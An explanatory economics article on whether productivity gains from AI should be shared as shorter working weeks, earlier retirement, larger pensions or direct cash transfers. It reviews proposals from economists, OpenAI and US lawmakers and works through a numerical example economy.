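# Shorter working lives or cash transfers: ways to share the productivity gains from AI

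## Four ways to hand on a productivity gain

Productivity is output per hour worked. When it rises, a society can produce the same amount in less time or more in the same time, and over the long run rich countries have done some of each. Artificial intelligence has reopened the debate about how to balance the two. If software takes over a large part of today's work, people could take the gain as free time, through shorter weeks or earlier retirement, or as income, through larger pensions or cash paid to everyone. They could also get neither, because when a firm doubles its productivity by making the same goods with half the staff hours, whether anyone besides its owners benefits depends on wages, prices, taxes and law.

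US productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half its pace in the boom of 1995–2004, the economist Chad Syverson reports in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026). Productivity is measured per hour worked, not per person, so mass unemployment caused by AI would count as a huge productivity gain. Dean Baker makes this point in *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb* (2026) about the fear that AI will take all the jobs. If it did, the few people still working would produce at least as much as everyone does now.

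The labour share is the usual measure of who gets the proceeds of a productivity gain. It is the fraction of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. If output per hour doubles, the labour share stays the same if hourly pay also doubles, but halves if hourly pay doesn't change.

Productivity gains ordinarily spread through higher wages and cheaper goods. A government, union or employer can deliberately share them in four other ways.

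Shorter hours come first because a single employer can grant them. *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (Axios, 2025) includes an interview with the head of a software start-up who had moved the company to a 32-hour week because of AI, with no change in pay. The staff took their gain as a day off, and the firm gave up whatever they would have produced that day.

Earlier retirement gives people the free time in one block at the end of working life. In the early 1980s, François Mitterrand's government lowered the age for a full French state pension from 65 to 60. In a pay-as-you-go system, which France's mostly is, current workers' contributions pay for the extra pensions.

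With larger pensions, people stop work at the same age and have more to live on. US Social Security does a version of this automatically, because its formula adjusts a worker's past earnings for the growth of average wages. People who retire after a long rise in wages therefore start on a bigger pension, but a productivity gain has to raise wages first. A funded pension, which pays out of assets saved and invested beforehand, depends more directly on profits.

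The last channel is the direct transfer, money that a government or public fund pays to people without requiring work or past contributions. A universal basic income (UBI) regularly pays the same amount to every person. The size of a dividend varies because the money comes from a fund's returns or a windfall. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue, and South Korea has a proposal for a national dividend. Universal basic capital is similar, but it gives everyone a stake in firms or a fund, so what they receive rises and falls with profits.

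### Forty per cent unemployment, or a three-day week

In April 2026 Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, published *AI, Unemployment and Work* on the blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that "to a first approximation" AI bringing 40% unemployment and AI bringing a three-day working week "are the same thing", though the first sounds catastrophic and the second sounds wonderful.

Tabarrok's arithmetic is right. If 100 people each work 40 hours a week, they work 4,000 hours in all. Laying off 40 of them cuts the total to 2,400 hours, and so does keeping all 100 on three eight-hour days. He says the difference between the two cases "boils down to distribution", and he thinks governments have more say over how work is distributed than over what AI does to the total. He suggests declaring an "AI dividend" in the form of extra holidays. His precedent is the long fall in American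 working hours since 1870, which did not leave a growing share of people without jobs.

Tabarrok's comparison of 40% unemployment with a three-day week leaves out pay. Suppose the 100 people earned $30 an hour, and machines now make up for the missing hours, so output is unchanged. The weekly payroll falls from $120,000 to $72,000 in both cases. With 40% unemployment, sixty people earn $1,200 a week and forty earn nothing. With the three-day week, everybody earns $720. The three-day week is plainly better, but either way $48,000 a week moves from workers to whoever owns the machines, less what the machines cost to buy and run. If the output sells for $200,000, the labour share drops from 60% to 36%.

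A three-day week at the old hourly wage spreads a loss of earnings evenly. It hands on the productivity gain only if hourly pay rises, in this case to $50, which would keep everyone's weekly earnings at $1,200. Tabarrok's holidays would hand on some of the gain if employers had to pay for them, since a paid day off raises the pay for each hour worked. They would not help people without jobs or change who owns the machines.

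Hours of work are also not interchangeable in practice, since a laid-off translator cannot take over two days of a nurse's week. Tabarrok accepts that AI may make some people unemployable, but he finds it easier to defend the idea that it will make most people more productive, including many with fewer skills.

Total hours need not fall. *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Tabarrok's argument with what executives told Fortune. Michael Manos, chief technology officer of the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet, had cut an eight-hour job to two hours and drew the opposite lesson: "now I can get 20 hours of work". The US head of the accounting firm KPMG expected to employ more people because each could handle more volume. If most firms behave like this, the gain will be extra output, and the only remaining question will be who receives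 the income from it.

### Who argues for what

OpenAI's 13-page paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, released on April 6, 2026, includes proposals to share productivity gains both as time and as money. These proposals use at least three of the four channels.

The paper asks governments to encourage employers and unions to run time-limited trials of a 32-hour or four-day week. In the passage that NDTV reproduced, the trials would involve "no loss in pay" and would "hold output and service levels constant". Firms would then turn the hours saved into "a permanent shorter week, bankable paid time off, or both". The proposal is cautious because it requires output to stay constant. Workers would get the hours that AI had already freed, and employers would keep their current output but forgo any extra they might have gained.

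Employers also have a role in pensions. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* urges companies to spend some of what AI saves them on larger retirement matches (the money an employer adds to a worker's pension savings), healthcare and "benefits bonuses" tied to productivity. It calls these "efficiency dividends". The name is confusing because no public fund pays them and they reach only people whose employer chooses to take part.

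For everyone else, the paper proposes a Public Wealth Fund, which would give every citizen, including people with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The fund could hold a range of long-term assets, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", which would be a dividend in the proper sense. The paper doesn't specify the fund's size or governance, and says only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together "how best to seed the Fund".

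In the same document, OpenAI explains why taxes would have to change. AI may shift income from wages to "corporate profits and capital gains", and the American payroll taxes that fund Social Security fall on wages. OpenAI's list of possible replacements includes higher taxes on large capital gains and on corporate income, and perhaps "taxes related to automated labor", but gives no rates. OpenAI also concedes the risk that "economic gains concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI".

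Noema's article *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* told readers to take OpenAI's paper seriously but also to suspect that it serves the company's interests. OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and has offered research grants of up to $100,000 to people who develop them. By September its emphasis had shifted. *The Participation Economy* (2026), which OpenAI addressed to G20 ministers, is mostly about helping more people build things and start firms with AI. It warns that "productivity gains may show up as more output rather than fewer hours worked".

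On September 8, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Mark Takano announced that they were reintroducing their Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act. This time, *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presented the bill as a way to make sure that workers benefit from AI. It would amend the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, the law behind the 40-hour week, so that overtime pay starts after 32 hours, according to *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2026). Employers could keep the 40-hour week by paying time and a half for the last eight hours, which would give workers money instead of time. The rule would cover "nonexempt" employees, those whom overtime law already protects, which leaves out many salaried managers and professionals.

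The 2024 version would lower the threshold over four years and bar employers from cutting weekly pay or benefits to match the shorter hours, according to a fact sheet from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*. That protection matters most because, as Tabarrok's arithmetic shows, employers could otherwise answer a 20% cut in hours with a 20% cut in pay. The AFL-CIO, the big American union federation, supports the bill, but Axios judged in 2025 that such a proposal was unlikely to get far in Congress. Sanders has also introduced a smaller measure, described in his office's *Sanders Introduces Bill to Guarantee Paid Vacation for U.S. Workers* (2026), that would guarantee every full-time worker at least two weeks of paid holiday a year.

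Baker, a left-leaning economist, would shorten the work year by modestly adjusting familiar policies. He would start overtime pay at 34 or 36 hours a week, raise the premium from 50% to 75%, and legally require at least two weeks of holiday, along with paid sick days and family leave. He notes that workers in Germany, France and other wealthy countries work 20–25% fewer hours a year than Americans.

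Part of Baker's case is work-sharing, the hope that firms will employ more people if each person works less. He estimates, as "a crude approximation", that cutting each worker's hours by 20% would create 20% more jobs. (If total hours stayed the same, the figure would be 25%.) This estimate relies on what economists call the lump-of-labour assumption, that the amount of work is fixed, so when one person leaves a job, another can take it. Baker grants that the real world is never so simple.

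He has no objection in principle to a universal basic income, but he thinks it would be hard to pass. A few years ago the Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress and still could not get a modest increase in the child tax credit through the Senate. A payment to every adult would be a far bigger request. He thinks a variation on laws that people have lived with for a century has a better chance.

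The heads of the AI companies mostly talk about income. In *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, Knight (2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. Amodei suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could finance a basic income. Knight also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2026 that he no longer believed a cash UBI would be enough by itself, and that he preferred public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", both of which would give citizens a stake in what AI produces.

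Elon Musk makes the most far-reaching claims, with the least explanation. At the White House in late September 2026, he said that AI and robots would most likely bring an age of abundance and "universal high income" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare than Elon Musk gets*). Knight reports his predictions that work will be optional in less than twenty years and that nobody will need to save. These are forecasts, and in the remarks that Knight quotes, Musk names no tax, fund or law that would transfer income from the owners of the robots to everybody else.

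Proposals for public ownership differ on how large the stake should be. Sanders wants the public to hold half the stock of AI companies such as OpenAI through a wealth fund, and Fortune reported in June 2026 that he would pay people $1,000 a year out of the government's stake. Altman asked for a meeting and told Sanders that he liked the principle but could not accept 50%, as Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership*. President Trump told reporters the same week that he found the idea of a partnership with the public interesting. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, Altman was floating 5% by July, which is still a surprising amount for a chief executive to offer.

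### A gain that has mostly not arrived

The productivity gains that all these people want to share barely show up in the statistics. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to the trade publication HRD America, far below Tabarrok's 40%. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, believes that AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Furman (2026), *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, attributes nearly all of AI's visible effect to spending. Companies are building data centres, and shareholders are buying more because they feel richer, which together have raised US output by about 0.6%.

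Federal Reserve staff economists reached a similar view in work they mostly finished in June. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs, and they attribute the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Official forecasters don't expect a boom either. In the Congressional Budget Office projection that Baker cites, productivity grows by 1.5% a year over the next decade, compared with 1.3% from 2005 to 2025 and 2.4% from 1947 to 1973. Such forecasts rely heavily on past trends and could badly miss a sudden break, but for now the case for using any of the four channels to respond to AI rests on gains that people expect.

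Shareholders can already benefit from a productivity gain that has yet to happen, because share prices reflect expected future profits. By Furman's count, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out, and their own value has more than tripled. People who hold those shares can sell them or borrow against them now. They could also lose these gains, and Furman warns that if the stock market gains vanish, much of the growth that came with them could disappear too.

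## How much time or money the same gain buys

A small example economy has 100 adults. Seventy-five work 1,800 hours a year (45 weeks of 40 hours) and 25 are pensioners. Each hour of work produces $50 of output. The labour share is 60%, so $30 goes to the worker and $20 to the firm's owners. Over a year the 75 workers put in 135,000 hours and produce $6.75 million. They receive $4.05 million in wages, or $54,000 each, and the owners receive $2.7 million in profit.

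Then AI raises productivity by 25%, and an hour of work produces $62.50.

### A fifth off the working year

If the 100 adults keep their output the same, they now need only 108,000 hours of work (108,000 × $62.50 = $6.75 million). Each worker's year falls from 1,800 hours to 1,440, which allows either a four-day, 32-hour week or nine more weeks off with a 40-hour week.

The gain was 25% but the cut is only 20%, because the new hours are the old hours divided by 1.25. In general, if productivity rises by a fraction *g* and output stays the same, hours can fall by

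1 − 1/(1 + *g*)

With output unchanged, a 50% productivity gain allows the working year to be cut by a third, and a doubling of productivity allows it to be halved. Cutting the working year by a fraction *c* requires a productivity gain of *c*/(1 − *c*), which is always larger than the cut.

Clemens Fuest, an economist who heads a German research institute, notes in the ifo Institute's *Four-Day Work Week?* (2023) that cutting hours by a fifth at the same monthly wage raises hourly wages by 25%. Firms can afford this only if productivity rises by as much. In the example it does, so hourly pay can rise from $30 to $37.50 while annual pay stays at $54,000 and profit at $2.7 million. Holger Schäfer of the German Economic Institute in Cologne makes the same calculation in DW's *Can Germany afford a 4-day workweek?* and calls a 25% boost "unrealistic". But he is asking whether shorter hours themselves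 could raise productivity that much, whereas in the example AI has already raised it. OpenAI's proposed 32-hour trials, at constant pay and output, would also need a 25% rise in hourly productivity.

If productivity grew at 1.5% a year, the official forecast that Baker cites, it would take 15 years to rise by 25%. At 3% a year, it would take seven and a half years.

Measured time savings from AI are smaller still. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) used a survey to estimate them. People who had used generative AI in the previous week worked 3.8% less on average. Across the whole workforce, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%, or about 25 hours (three working days) in an 1,800-hour year. Roughly half the users saved little or no time, while a small group reported savings above 20%.

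Experiments on single tasks find larger gains. Most of those done in real workplaces find gains of 15–30%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But a job contains many tasks. If AI makes people 25% faster at tasks that fill a quarter of their working week, they save a fifth of the time those tasks took, or 5% of their total hours.

### Baker's 180 billion hours

In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, Baker (2026) starts with 150 million American workers at 1,800 hours a year, or 270 billion hours in total. He supposes that AI raises productivity by a third over a decade, takes that third straight off the hours, and says the country could produce the same output in 180 billion hours. That would be 1,200 hours per worker, about 10% below the German working year of 1,330 hours. He adds that with a 30-hour week, everyone could have 12 weeks of paid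 holiday.

The correct figure is 202.5 billion hours. Baker cut the hours by a third when he should have divided them by one and a third. Each worker would work 1,350 hours a year, slightly more than a German does now, and a 30-hour week would leave seven weeks of holiday instead of twelve.

Cutting hours to 180 billion takes a 50% productivity gain, or growth of 4.1% a year over ten years, against 2.9% a year for a gain of a third. The difference matters because Baker had written a month earlier that 3% a year over the next decade would be "very impressive" (*Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, Baker (2026)). His broader argument mostly holds, since a gain of a third would still let Americans work a quarter less without producing less, and they would then work roughly as many hours as Germans do now.

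Like Tabarrok's comparison, Baker's calculation leaves out pay. A worker who went from 1,800 hours to 1,350 at the same hourly wage would lose a quarter of their income.

### Retiring eight years earlier

The 100 adults could instead keep the 1,800-hour year and retire earlier. If everyone starts work at 25, retires at 65 and dies a little after 78, and there are the same number of people at every age, then 75 of the adults are workers and 25 are pensioners, as before. Since 108,000 hours are now enough, only 60 people need to work. Careers shorten from 40 years to 32, people retire at 57, and 40 of the 100 adults are pensioners.

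Cutting careers by eight years gives people as much free time over a lifetime as the shorter week does. Forty years at 1,440 hours a year and 32 years at 1,800 both come to 57,600 hours of work, 14,400 fewer than before. But a shorter week at unchanged pay barely affects the pension system, while the shorter career changes it a great deal.

In a pay-as-you-go system, this year's contributions pay for this year's pensions. Bertrand (2025), in *Pay-As-You-Go Pension System*, a set of lecture notes, starts from that balance. Let *c* be the contribution rate, *W* the average wage, *L* the number of workers, *P* the number of pensioners and *B* the average pension. Then

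*c* × *W* × *L* = *P* × *B*

Dividing both sides by *W* × *L* gives

*c* = (*P*/*L*) × (*B*/*W*)

*P*/*L* is the dependency ratio, the number of pensioners per worker, and *B*/*W* is the replacement rate, the average pension as a fraction of the average wage. The contribution rate is the product of the two. A government that wants to change one of these three rates has to let at least one of the others change too, or find money outside the system.

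Real pension systems roughly fit this. *Population Aging and the Rising Cost of Public Pensions* (Bongaarts, 2004) gives figures for the G7 countries in 2000. The United States had 0.27 pensioners per worker and an average public pension of 31% of average earnings, so pensions cost 8% of earnings. Italy had 0.71 pensioners per worker and an average pension of 49% of average earnings, so pensions cost 35%. Contribution rates are close to these costs but need not match them. The American system was running a surplus at the time, while France, Germany and Italy supplemented contributions with general taxation.

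In the example, suppose the replacement rate is 45%. Before the gain there is one pensioner for every three workers, so the contribution rate is 15%. A worker earns $54,000, pays $8,100 in contributions and takes home $45,900. A pensioner gets $24,300.

With 60 workers and 40 pensioners, the dependency ratio doubles to two-thirds, because each person who retires early adds one pensioner and removes one worker. The contribution rate also doubles, to 30%. This moves the example from roughly Japan's position in 2000 to roughly Italy's.

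If hourly pay keeps up with productivity, the worker now earns $67,500, pays $20,250 in contributions and takes home $47,250. Gross pay has risen by 25%, but take-home pay has risen by only 3%. The pension rises by the full 25%, to $30,375, because it follows gross wages and pensioners pay no contributions.

Take-home pay and pensions both rise even though total output hasn't, because 15 people who used to be workers on $45,900 are now pensioners on $30,375. The money they no longer receive pays for everyone else's increase. Over a whole life, a person collects $2.16 million in take-home pay and pension both before and after the change, but works eight fewer years.

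All of this depends on the raise. If hourly pay stays at $30 and the owners keep the gain, the worker still earns $54,000 but pays $16,200 in contributions, so take-home pay drops by 18% to $37,800. If the government keeps the contribution rate at 15%, the replacement rate has to fall to 22.5%, and the pension is about $15,200 even after the raise.

Tying pensions to take-home pay spreads the cost more evenly. An article in N-IUSSP, a magazine about population research, recommends this. It gives the contribution rate as *Sp*/(*A* + *Sp*), where *S* is the number of pensioners, *A* the number of workers and *p* the pension as a share of take-home pay. In the example, *p* starts at about 53%. If *p* stays there when careers shorten, the contribution rate rises to 26% instead of 30%, and take-home pay and pensions both rise by 8.7%.

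### Taking the gain as money

If everyone keeps working as before, the 135,000 hours produce $8.44 million, which is $1,687,500 more than they used to. The increase comes to $67,500 each if it is shared among the 25 pensioners, or $16,875 each if it is shared among all 100 adults.

But the money first reaches firms, as wages or profit. If the labour share stays at 60%, each worker gets a raise of $13,500 and the owners get an extra $675,000 between them. If pensions also stay at 45% of wages, each pensioner automatically gets another $6,075 a year, funded by contributions from workers' raises. Pensioners then receive only 9% of the gain, while workers keep 51% after contributions and owners keep 40%.

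Contributions on wages could not provide the full $67,500 per pensioner without leaving workers poorer than they started. Even if workers contributed their whole raise, each pensioner would get only $40,500 more. The other $27,000 goes to profits, so a government would have to tax profits to collect it. The full amount would bring the pension to $91,800, more than a third above the average wage. I know of no proposal like that, and the figure is useful only as an upper limit.

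Paying out the whole gain directly would take a 20% tax on all wages and profits. After tax, wages would return to $54,000 and profits to $2.7 million, and every adult would get $16,875. If the whole gain had gone to profits, the same payment would need a 38% tax on profits alone. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) raises the question of whether to tax capital, labour or AI itself, and suggests tying a basic income to a quantity such as total output. In the example, the payment would be fixed at 20% of output per adult, so it would grow with the economy.

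The table shows the effect of putting the whole gain into each channel, and what happens with no new policy and a constant labour share. Workers' income is measured after pension contributions and any tax that funds the transfer.

| | Hours a year | Years of work | Worker's income | Pensioner's income | Profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 1,800 | 40 | $45,900 | $24,300 | $2.7m |
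| Shorter hours, same annual pay | 1,440 | 40 | $45,900 | $24,300 | $2.7m |
| Earlier retirement | 1,800 | 32 | $47,250 | $30,375 | $2.7m |
| Larger pensions | 1,800 | 40 | $45,900 | $91,800 | $2.7m |
| Direct transfer | 1,800 | 40 | $62,775 | $41,175 | $2.7m |
| No new policy | 1,800 | 40 | $57,375 | $30,375 | $3.4m |

### Who gives something up

Nobody in the table has to be worse off than before the gain, but people can still get less than they otherwise would have, and they bargain over that too.

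The shorter week costs the owners $675,000 a year in profit compared with everyone having kept working the same hours. Workers take the whole gain as time instead of a raise. Each hour of free time costs $62.50 in output, of which $37.50 would have been wages and $25 profit. Fuest observes that Germans who want a four-day week and accept the lower pay can already have one if their employer agrees, but the $25 in lost profit is one reason an employer might refuse.

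Pensioners gain nothing from a shorter week, since they have no working hours to cut, and they can lose income. If hours fall by 20% and hourly pay stays at $30, annual pay drops to $43,200, and a pension set at 45% of pay falls from $24,300 to $19,440. Fuest makes this objection to the four-day week in Germany, where pensions are pay-as-you-go. Workers would have chosen to consume less in return for a free day, but pensioners would have to consume less without getting any extra free time.

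Fuest also points out that governments can't tax leisure. If taxes take 30% of all income, the government in the example would collect about $506,000 more if the gain went into larger output, but no extra revenue if it went into a shorter week.

Earlier retirement is better for people who have already retired, at least when pensions follow wages, because they get the 25% increase without having worked any less. A direct transfer helps both pensioners and workers more. Compared with no new policy, it leaves each worker $5,400 better off and each pensioner $10,800 better off, all at the owners' expense. Some of the 100 adults may be owners, and those with large holdings would lose more in profit than they received.

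A country can split the gain between time and money. If the 75 workers cut their hours by 10%, to 1,620, output still grows by 12.5%, so half the gain goes to each. In practice, countries have mostly favoured money. Schor (2025), a sociologist who has studied four-day-week trials, told a US Senate committee that the United States had used less than 8% of its productivity growth since 1973 to reduce hours, while Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and France had used between 25% and 38%. In the example, the American share would cut the working year by fewer than 30 hours, and the European shares would cut it by 90 to 137.

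### What the sums assume

The example assumes that the labour share stays constant, though AI may well push it down, and that firms use their buildings and machines as fully as before. An office worker with better software can finish five days' work in four. But giving an operator an AI assistant doesn't make a furnace or a bus run 25% faster, so it has to run for as many hours as before. Fuest expects industrial firms to need more staff for this reason if the four-day week becomes the norm. Firms would have to find and train people to cover the fifth day.

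Workers must also be interchangeable, as Baker assumes when equating 150 million jobs at 40 hours a week with 300 million at 20. In the example, either cutting everyone's week or retiring the 15 oldest workers removes 27,000 hours. The two options have the same effect on output only if an hour of a 60-year-old engineer's work is worth the same as an hour of a trainee's.

AI is also unlikely to help every job equally. Suppose that half the workers get no gain and the other half have to free up all 27,000 hours. The second half's productivity would need to rise by 67%, and they could then work 1,080 hours a year while the first half still worked 1,800. To bring everybody to 1,440, some workers would have to move between the two kinds of job.

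The last assumption is that people get no more done per hour when they work less. If fatigue slows workers down, a shorter week would raise their output per hour and offset part of the lost output. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) recounts the economist Edward Denison's 1962 guess that cutting a 40-hour week by 10% would lower output by only 6%. If a 20% cut followed the same pattern, output would fall by about 12%, and a 14% productivity gain would make up for it, rather than the 25% needed if output per hour stayed the same.

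Pencavel's own evidence gives less reason to count on this. He analysed records of British munitions workers from the First World War, most of them women, whose working weeks ranged from 24 to more than 72 hours. Beyond a certain number of hours, extra time added less and less output, but below that number output was proportional to hours, as in the example. Slides from the OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly rich countries, report roughly the same proportionality in modern studies of firms, but list no studies of how a national cut in normal working hours affects productivity.

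## Whether people are better off with free time or with income

When a worker's pay rises from $30 to $37.50 an hour, each hour off costs $7.50 more in lost wages, which is a reason to work longer. Economists call this the substitution effect. But the worker is also richer, and richer people usually want more free time, which is a reason to work less. This is the income effect. *Some Welfare Economics of Working Time* (FitzRoy and Jin, 2021) explains that which effect is stronger can't be determined from theory alone, so higher wages can either lengthen or shorten hours.

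People who can choose their hours work until another hour's pay is worth no more to them than an hour off. After a 25% raise, an hour's work buys 25% more, but an extra dollar matters less to someone who is better off. If the value of an extra dollar falls by 20%, the two effects cancel out (1.25 × 0.8 = 1) and hours stay the same. If it falls by more than that, people work less.

Over the long run, the income effect has been slightly stronger than the substitution effect. Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that hours worked fall by a little under 0.5% a year across countries and through history, with the post-war United States as an exception. At 0.5% a year, an 1,800-hour working year would take about 45 years to fall to 1,440 hours.

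Early evidence on whether AI gives workers more free time is mixed. Among the Korean workers surveyed for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, those who saved more time with AI did not report producing more. The researchers conclude that workers mostly kept the time as leisure on the job. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used time diaries from 2004–2023, most of which predate ChatGPT, and found longer hours and less leisure in occupations more exposed to AI. A person who moves into a highly exposed job works 3.5 hours more a week, according to Emory Business' *Artificial intelligence and the extended workday* (2025). Jiang and colleagues attribute the longer hours partly to the substitution effect, since AI makes an hour of work more productive, and partly to closer monitoring and workers' weaker bargaining position.

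### The case for cash

Cash that doesn't depend on work has only an income effect. Swedish lottery winners earn about 10 cents less for each extra dollar they receive, according to research cited in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026). Cash is attractive because each person can decide whether to use it to buy goods or to work less.

In the example economy of 75 workers and 25 pensioners, a compulsory shorter week leaves every worker with 1,440 hours of work and $45,900 a year. If the government instead pays out the whole gain as a direct transfer, a worker who stays at 1,800 hours has $62,775. A worker who prefers more free time can drop to 1,440 hours and still have about $53,600, because the others still produce the extra output that funds the transfer. Both do better than under the compulsory week. If all 75 cut their hours and the tax stayed at 20%, the transfer would shrink and each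 would have about $50,200. That is still more than under the compulsory week, but the owners would be paying for the difference.

Some people would stop working if they received a basic income. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, don't count this as an economic loss, because only the need for money kept these people in jobs that weren't worth doing for the wage they paid. The tax that funds the payment, however, reduces what people earn from an extra hour and so discourages some work they would otherwise have chosen to do.

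The argument for cash assumes that people can choose their hours and that their choice doesn't affect anyone else. Often neither is true.

### Where individual choice breaks down

Most employees can't drop to 1,440 hours just because they want to. FitzRoy and Jin write that British family doctors can choose their hours, while most other skilled workers must work full time or not at all. Some of this rigidity comes from the work itself. Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025) quotes results from a six-month experiment with 6,000 workers, half of whom got an AI tool. Those who used it spent three hours less on email each week, but their time in meetings, which they couldn't cut on their own, hardly changed.

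In *Work Hours Mismatch*, Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2024) used payroll records from Washington State to measure how badly fixed hours suit workers. They inferred how much hours mattered to workers from which employers they voluntarily moved to. On average, actual hours differed from what workers wanted by about 15%, and workers would have needed a 12% raise to make up for the difference.

The problem is real, but most of these workers wanted longer hours. Prime-age workers would have accepted an extra hour for only 50–60% of their usual wage, and low-paid workers were furthest from the hours they wanted. A compulsory shorter week would make this mismatch worse. A right to choose one's hours, which FitzRoy and Jin also support, would help people who want more work as well as those who want less.

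Workers may also put in long hours to win promotion. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, studied two large American law firms. Partners share the profits, so they want new partners who will work hard without being pushed. They can't observe that trait in young lawyers directly, so they look at billable hours. Lawyers who want to become partners therefore work longer than they would like. If only one firm relaxed its demands, it would attract the people its partners were trying to screen out.

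Cash doesn't let a young lawyer work less without looking uncommitted. In a survey described in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motives* (Rebitzer and Taylor, 2010), most young lawyers said they would take shorter hours with lower pay, but only if their colleagues cut their hours too. This is good evidence for a shared limit on hours, at least in law firms. *Agglomeration and Hours Worked* reports a pattern consistent with this. Young lawyers worked about two hours more a week in bigger cities than in smaller ones, while middle-aged male lawyers worked about the same in both.

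*Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019) reports an experiment on whether competition makes people work longer. Students were paid $25 to try a tablet program for at least ten minutes and asked to stay for up to 40. Only 7% stayed the full time, compared with 55% when the best performer in each group of four won another $30. But paying each student for their own output, without competition, had about the same effect. In both cases the employer got useful work from the extra time, so a limit on hours would prevent some real production as well as some work done for show.

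There is less evidence of a rat race outside elite professions. *For Love or Money?* (2007) reports that tying raises, bonuses and promotions to performance has little effect on the hours people work or want to work. The Sanders–Takano bill would leave out many salaried professionals, for whom the case for a shared limit is strongest.

People also work to keep up with their neighbours. If everyone on a street works overtime to buy a bigger car, they all have less free time and nobody's car stands out. FitzRoy and Jin cite surveys in which richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, although average happiness in rich countries hasn't risen with half a century of growth. Competition for status could explain this, but so could people getting used to higher incomes. If status is the problem, a tax on income or spending would address it more directly than a limit on hours,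 and a tax-funded cash transfer already includes such a tax.

Finally, a free Tuesday is worth less if friends and family are at work. There is little direct evidence on how much less, but people clearly care when their time off falls. Equitable Growth's *Are employees willing to forgo pay for better work schedules?* describes an experiment with about 7,000 job applicants. On average, they would have given up 20% of their wages to avoid irregular schedules with evening and weekend work, though some may have wanted that time for childcare or sleep rather than for seeing friends and family. The value of shared time is an argument for common days off, which a 32-hour limit doesn't guarantee because employers could stagger the free days. Tabarrok's extra holidays would do better if everyone took them on the same day.

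### What people want when asked

Surveys also suggest that a compulsory shorter week would force many people to work less than they want. In May 1985, an official US survey asked employees whether they would prefer the same, fewer or more hours at the same rate of pay. Shank (1986) reports that most preferred the same hours, about a quarter wanted more hours and more money, and only 8% wanted fewer hours and less money. Surveys in 1966 and 1978 gave similar results.

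More recent British figures are more evenly split. FitzRoy and Jin report that about 3 million people want more work, and a similar number, around 10% of the working population, want shorter hours even for less pay. Among more than 500 young American lawyers surveyed in 2024, over half would take a pay cut for fewer billable hours, according to WorkLife's *Gen Z lawyers grapple with work-life balance reality* (2024).

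The 1985 question was whether people would give up income they already had for more time off. With a productivity gain, people could choose between a raise and more time off at the same pay. Giving up a future raise probably hurts less than taking a pay cut, so the 8% may understate how many people would choose time.

How much people enjoy compulsory free time also depends on how they spend it. In *Employee Response to Compulsory Short-Time Work*, Fuchs and Jacobsen studied employees whose firm had cut their hours. Those who spent the extra time on leisure were much happier with the shorter hours than those who spent it on housework or on unpaid work for the company.

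An overtime rule allows longer weeks, but the employer decides whether to pay for them, so a cashier who wants 40 hours may get only 32.

### Who should stop working first

Korinek and Juelfs ask how a society should divide up work as machines produce more of its output. They begin with one person who splits their time between work and leisure. Let *w* be what the person could produce by working every available hour, *ℓ* the share of time they actually work, and *T* their income from other sources, such as investments or a basic income. The person consumes *c* = *wℓ* + *T*, and the best choice of hours satisfies

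*w* × *u*′(*c*) = *v*′(1 − *ℓ*)

Here *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little more consumption and *v*′(1 − *ℓ*) is the value of a little more leisure. As *T* rises, extra consumption matters less and the person works less. Eventually even the first hour of work isn't worth the leisure the person would give up, and they stop working. People with a low *w* stop at a lower *T*.

Korinek and Juelfs then imagine a planner who runs the whole economy and counts everyone's welfare equally. The planner gives everyone the same amount to consume, because an extra dollar does the most good for whoever has least. The planner assigns most of the work to the most productive people, because everyone values an hour off equally but society loses less output when a less productive person takes it.

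Suppose one person could produce 100 units by working every available hour and another could produce 40. Suppose too that each 1% increase in consumption or leisure always adds the same amount to a person's welfare. Without machines, the planner has the first person work 65% of the time and the second 12.5%, and each consumes 35 units. The second person should stop working when machines add 20 units, and the first should keep working until machines add 200 units.

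The order in which people should stop working also depends on how much they like their jobs. If two people are equally unproductive, the one who dislikes the job should stop first, and people who value their work enough should keep working even if it produces nothing.

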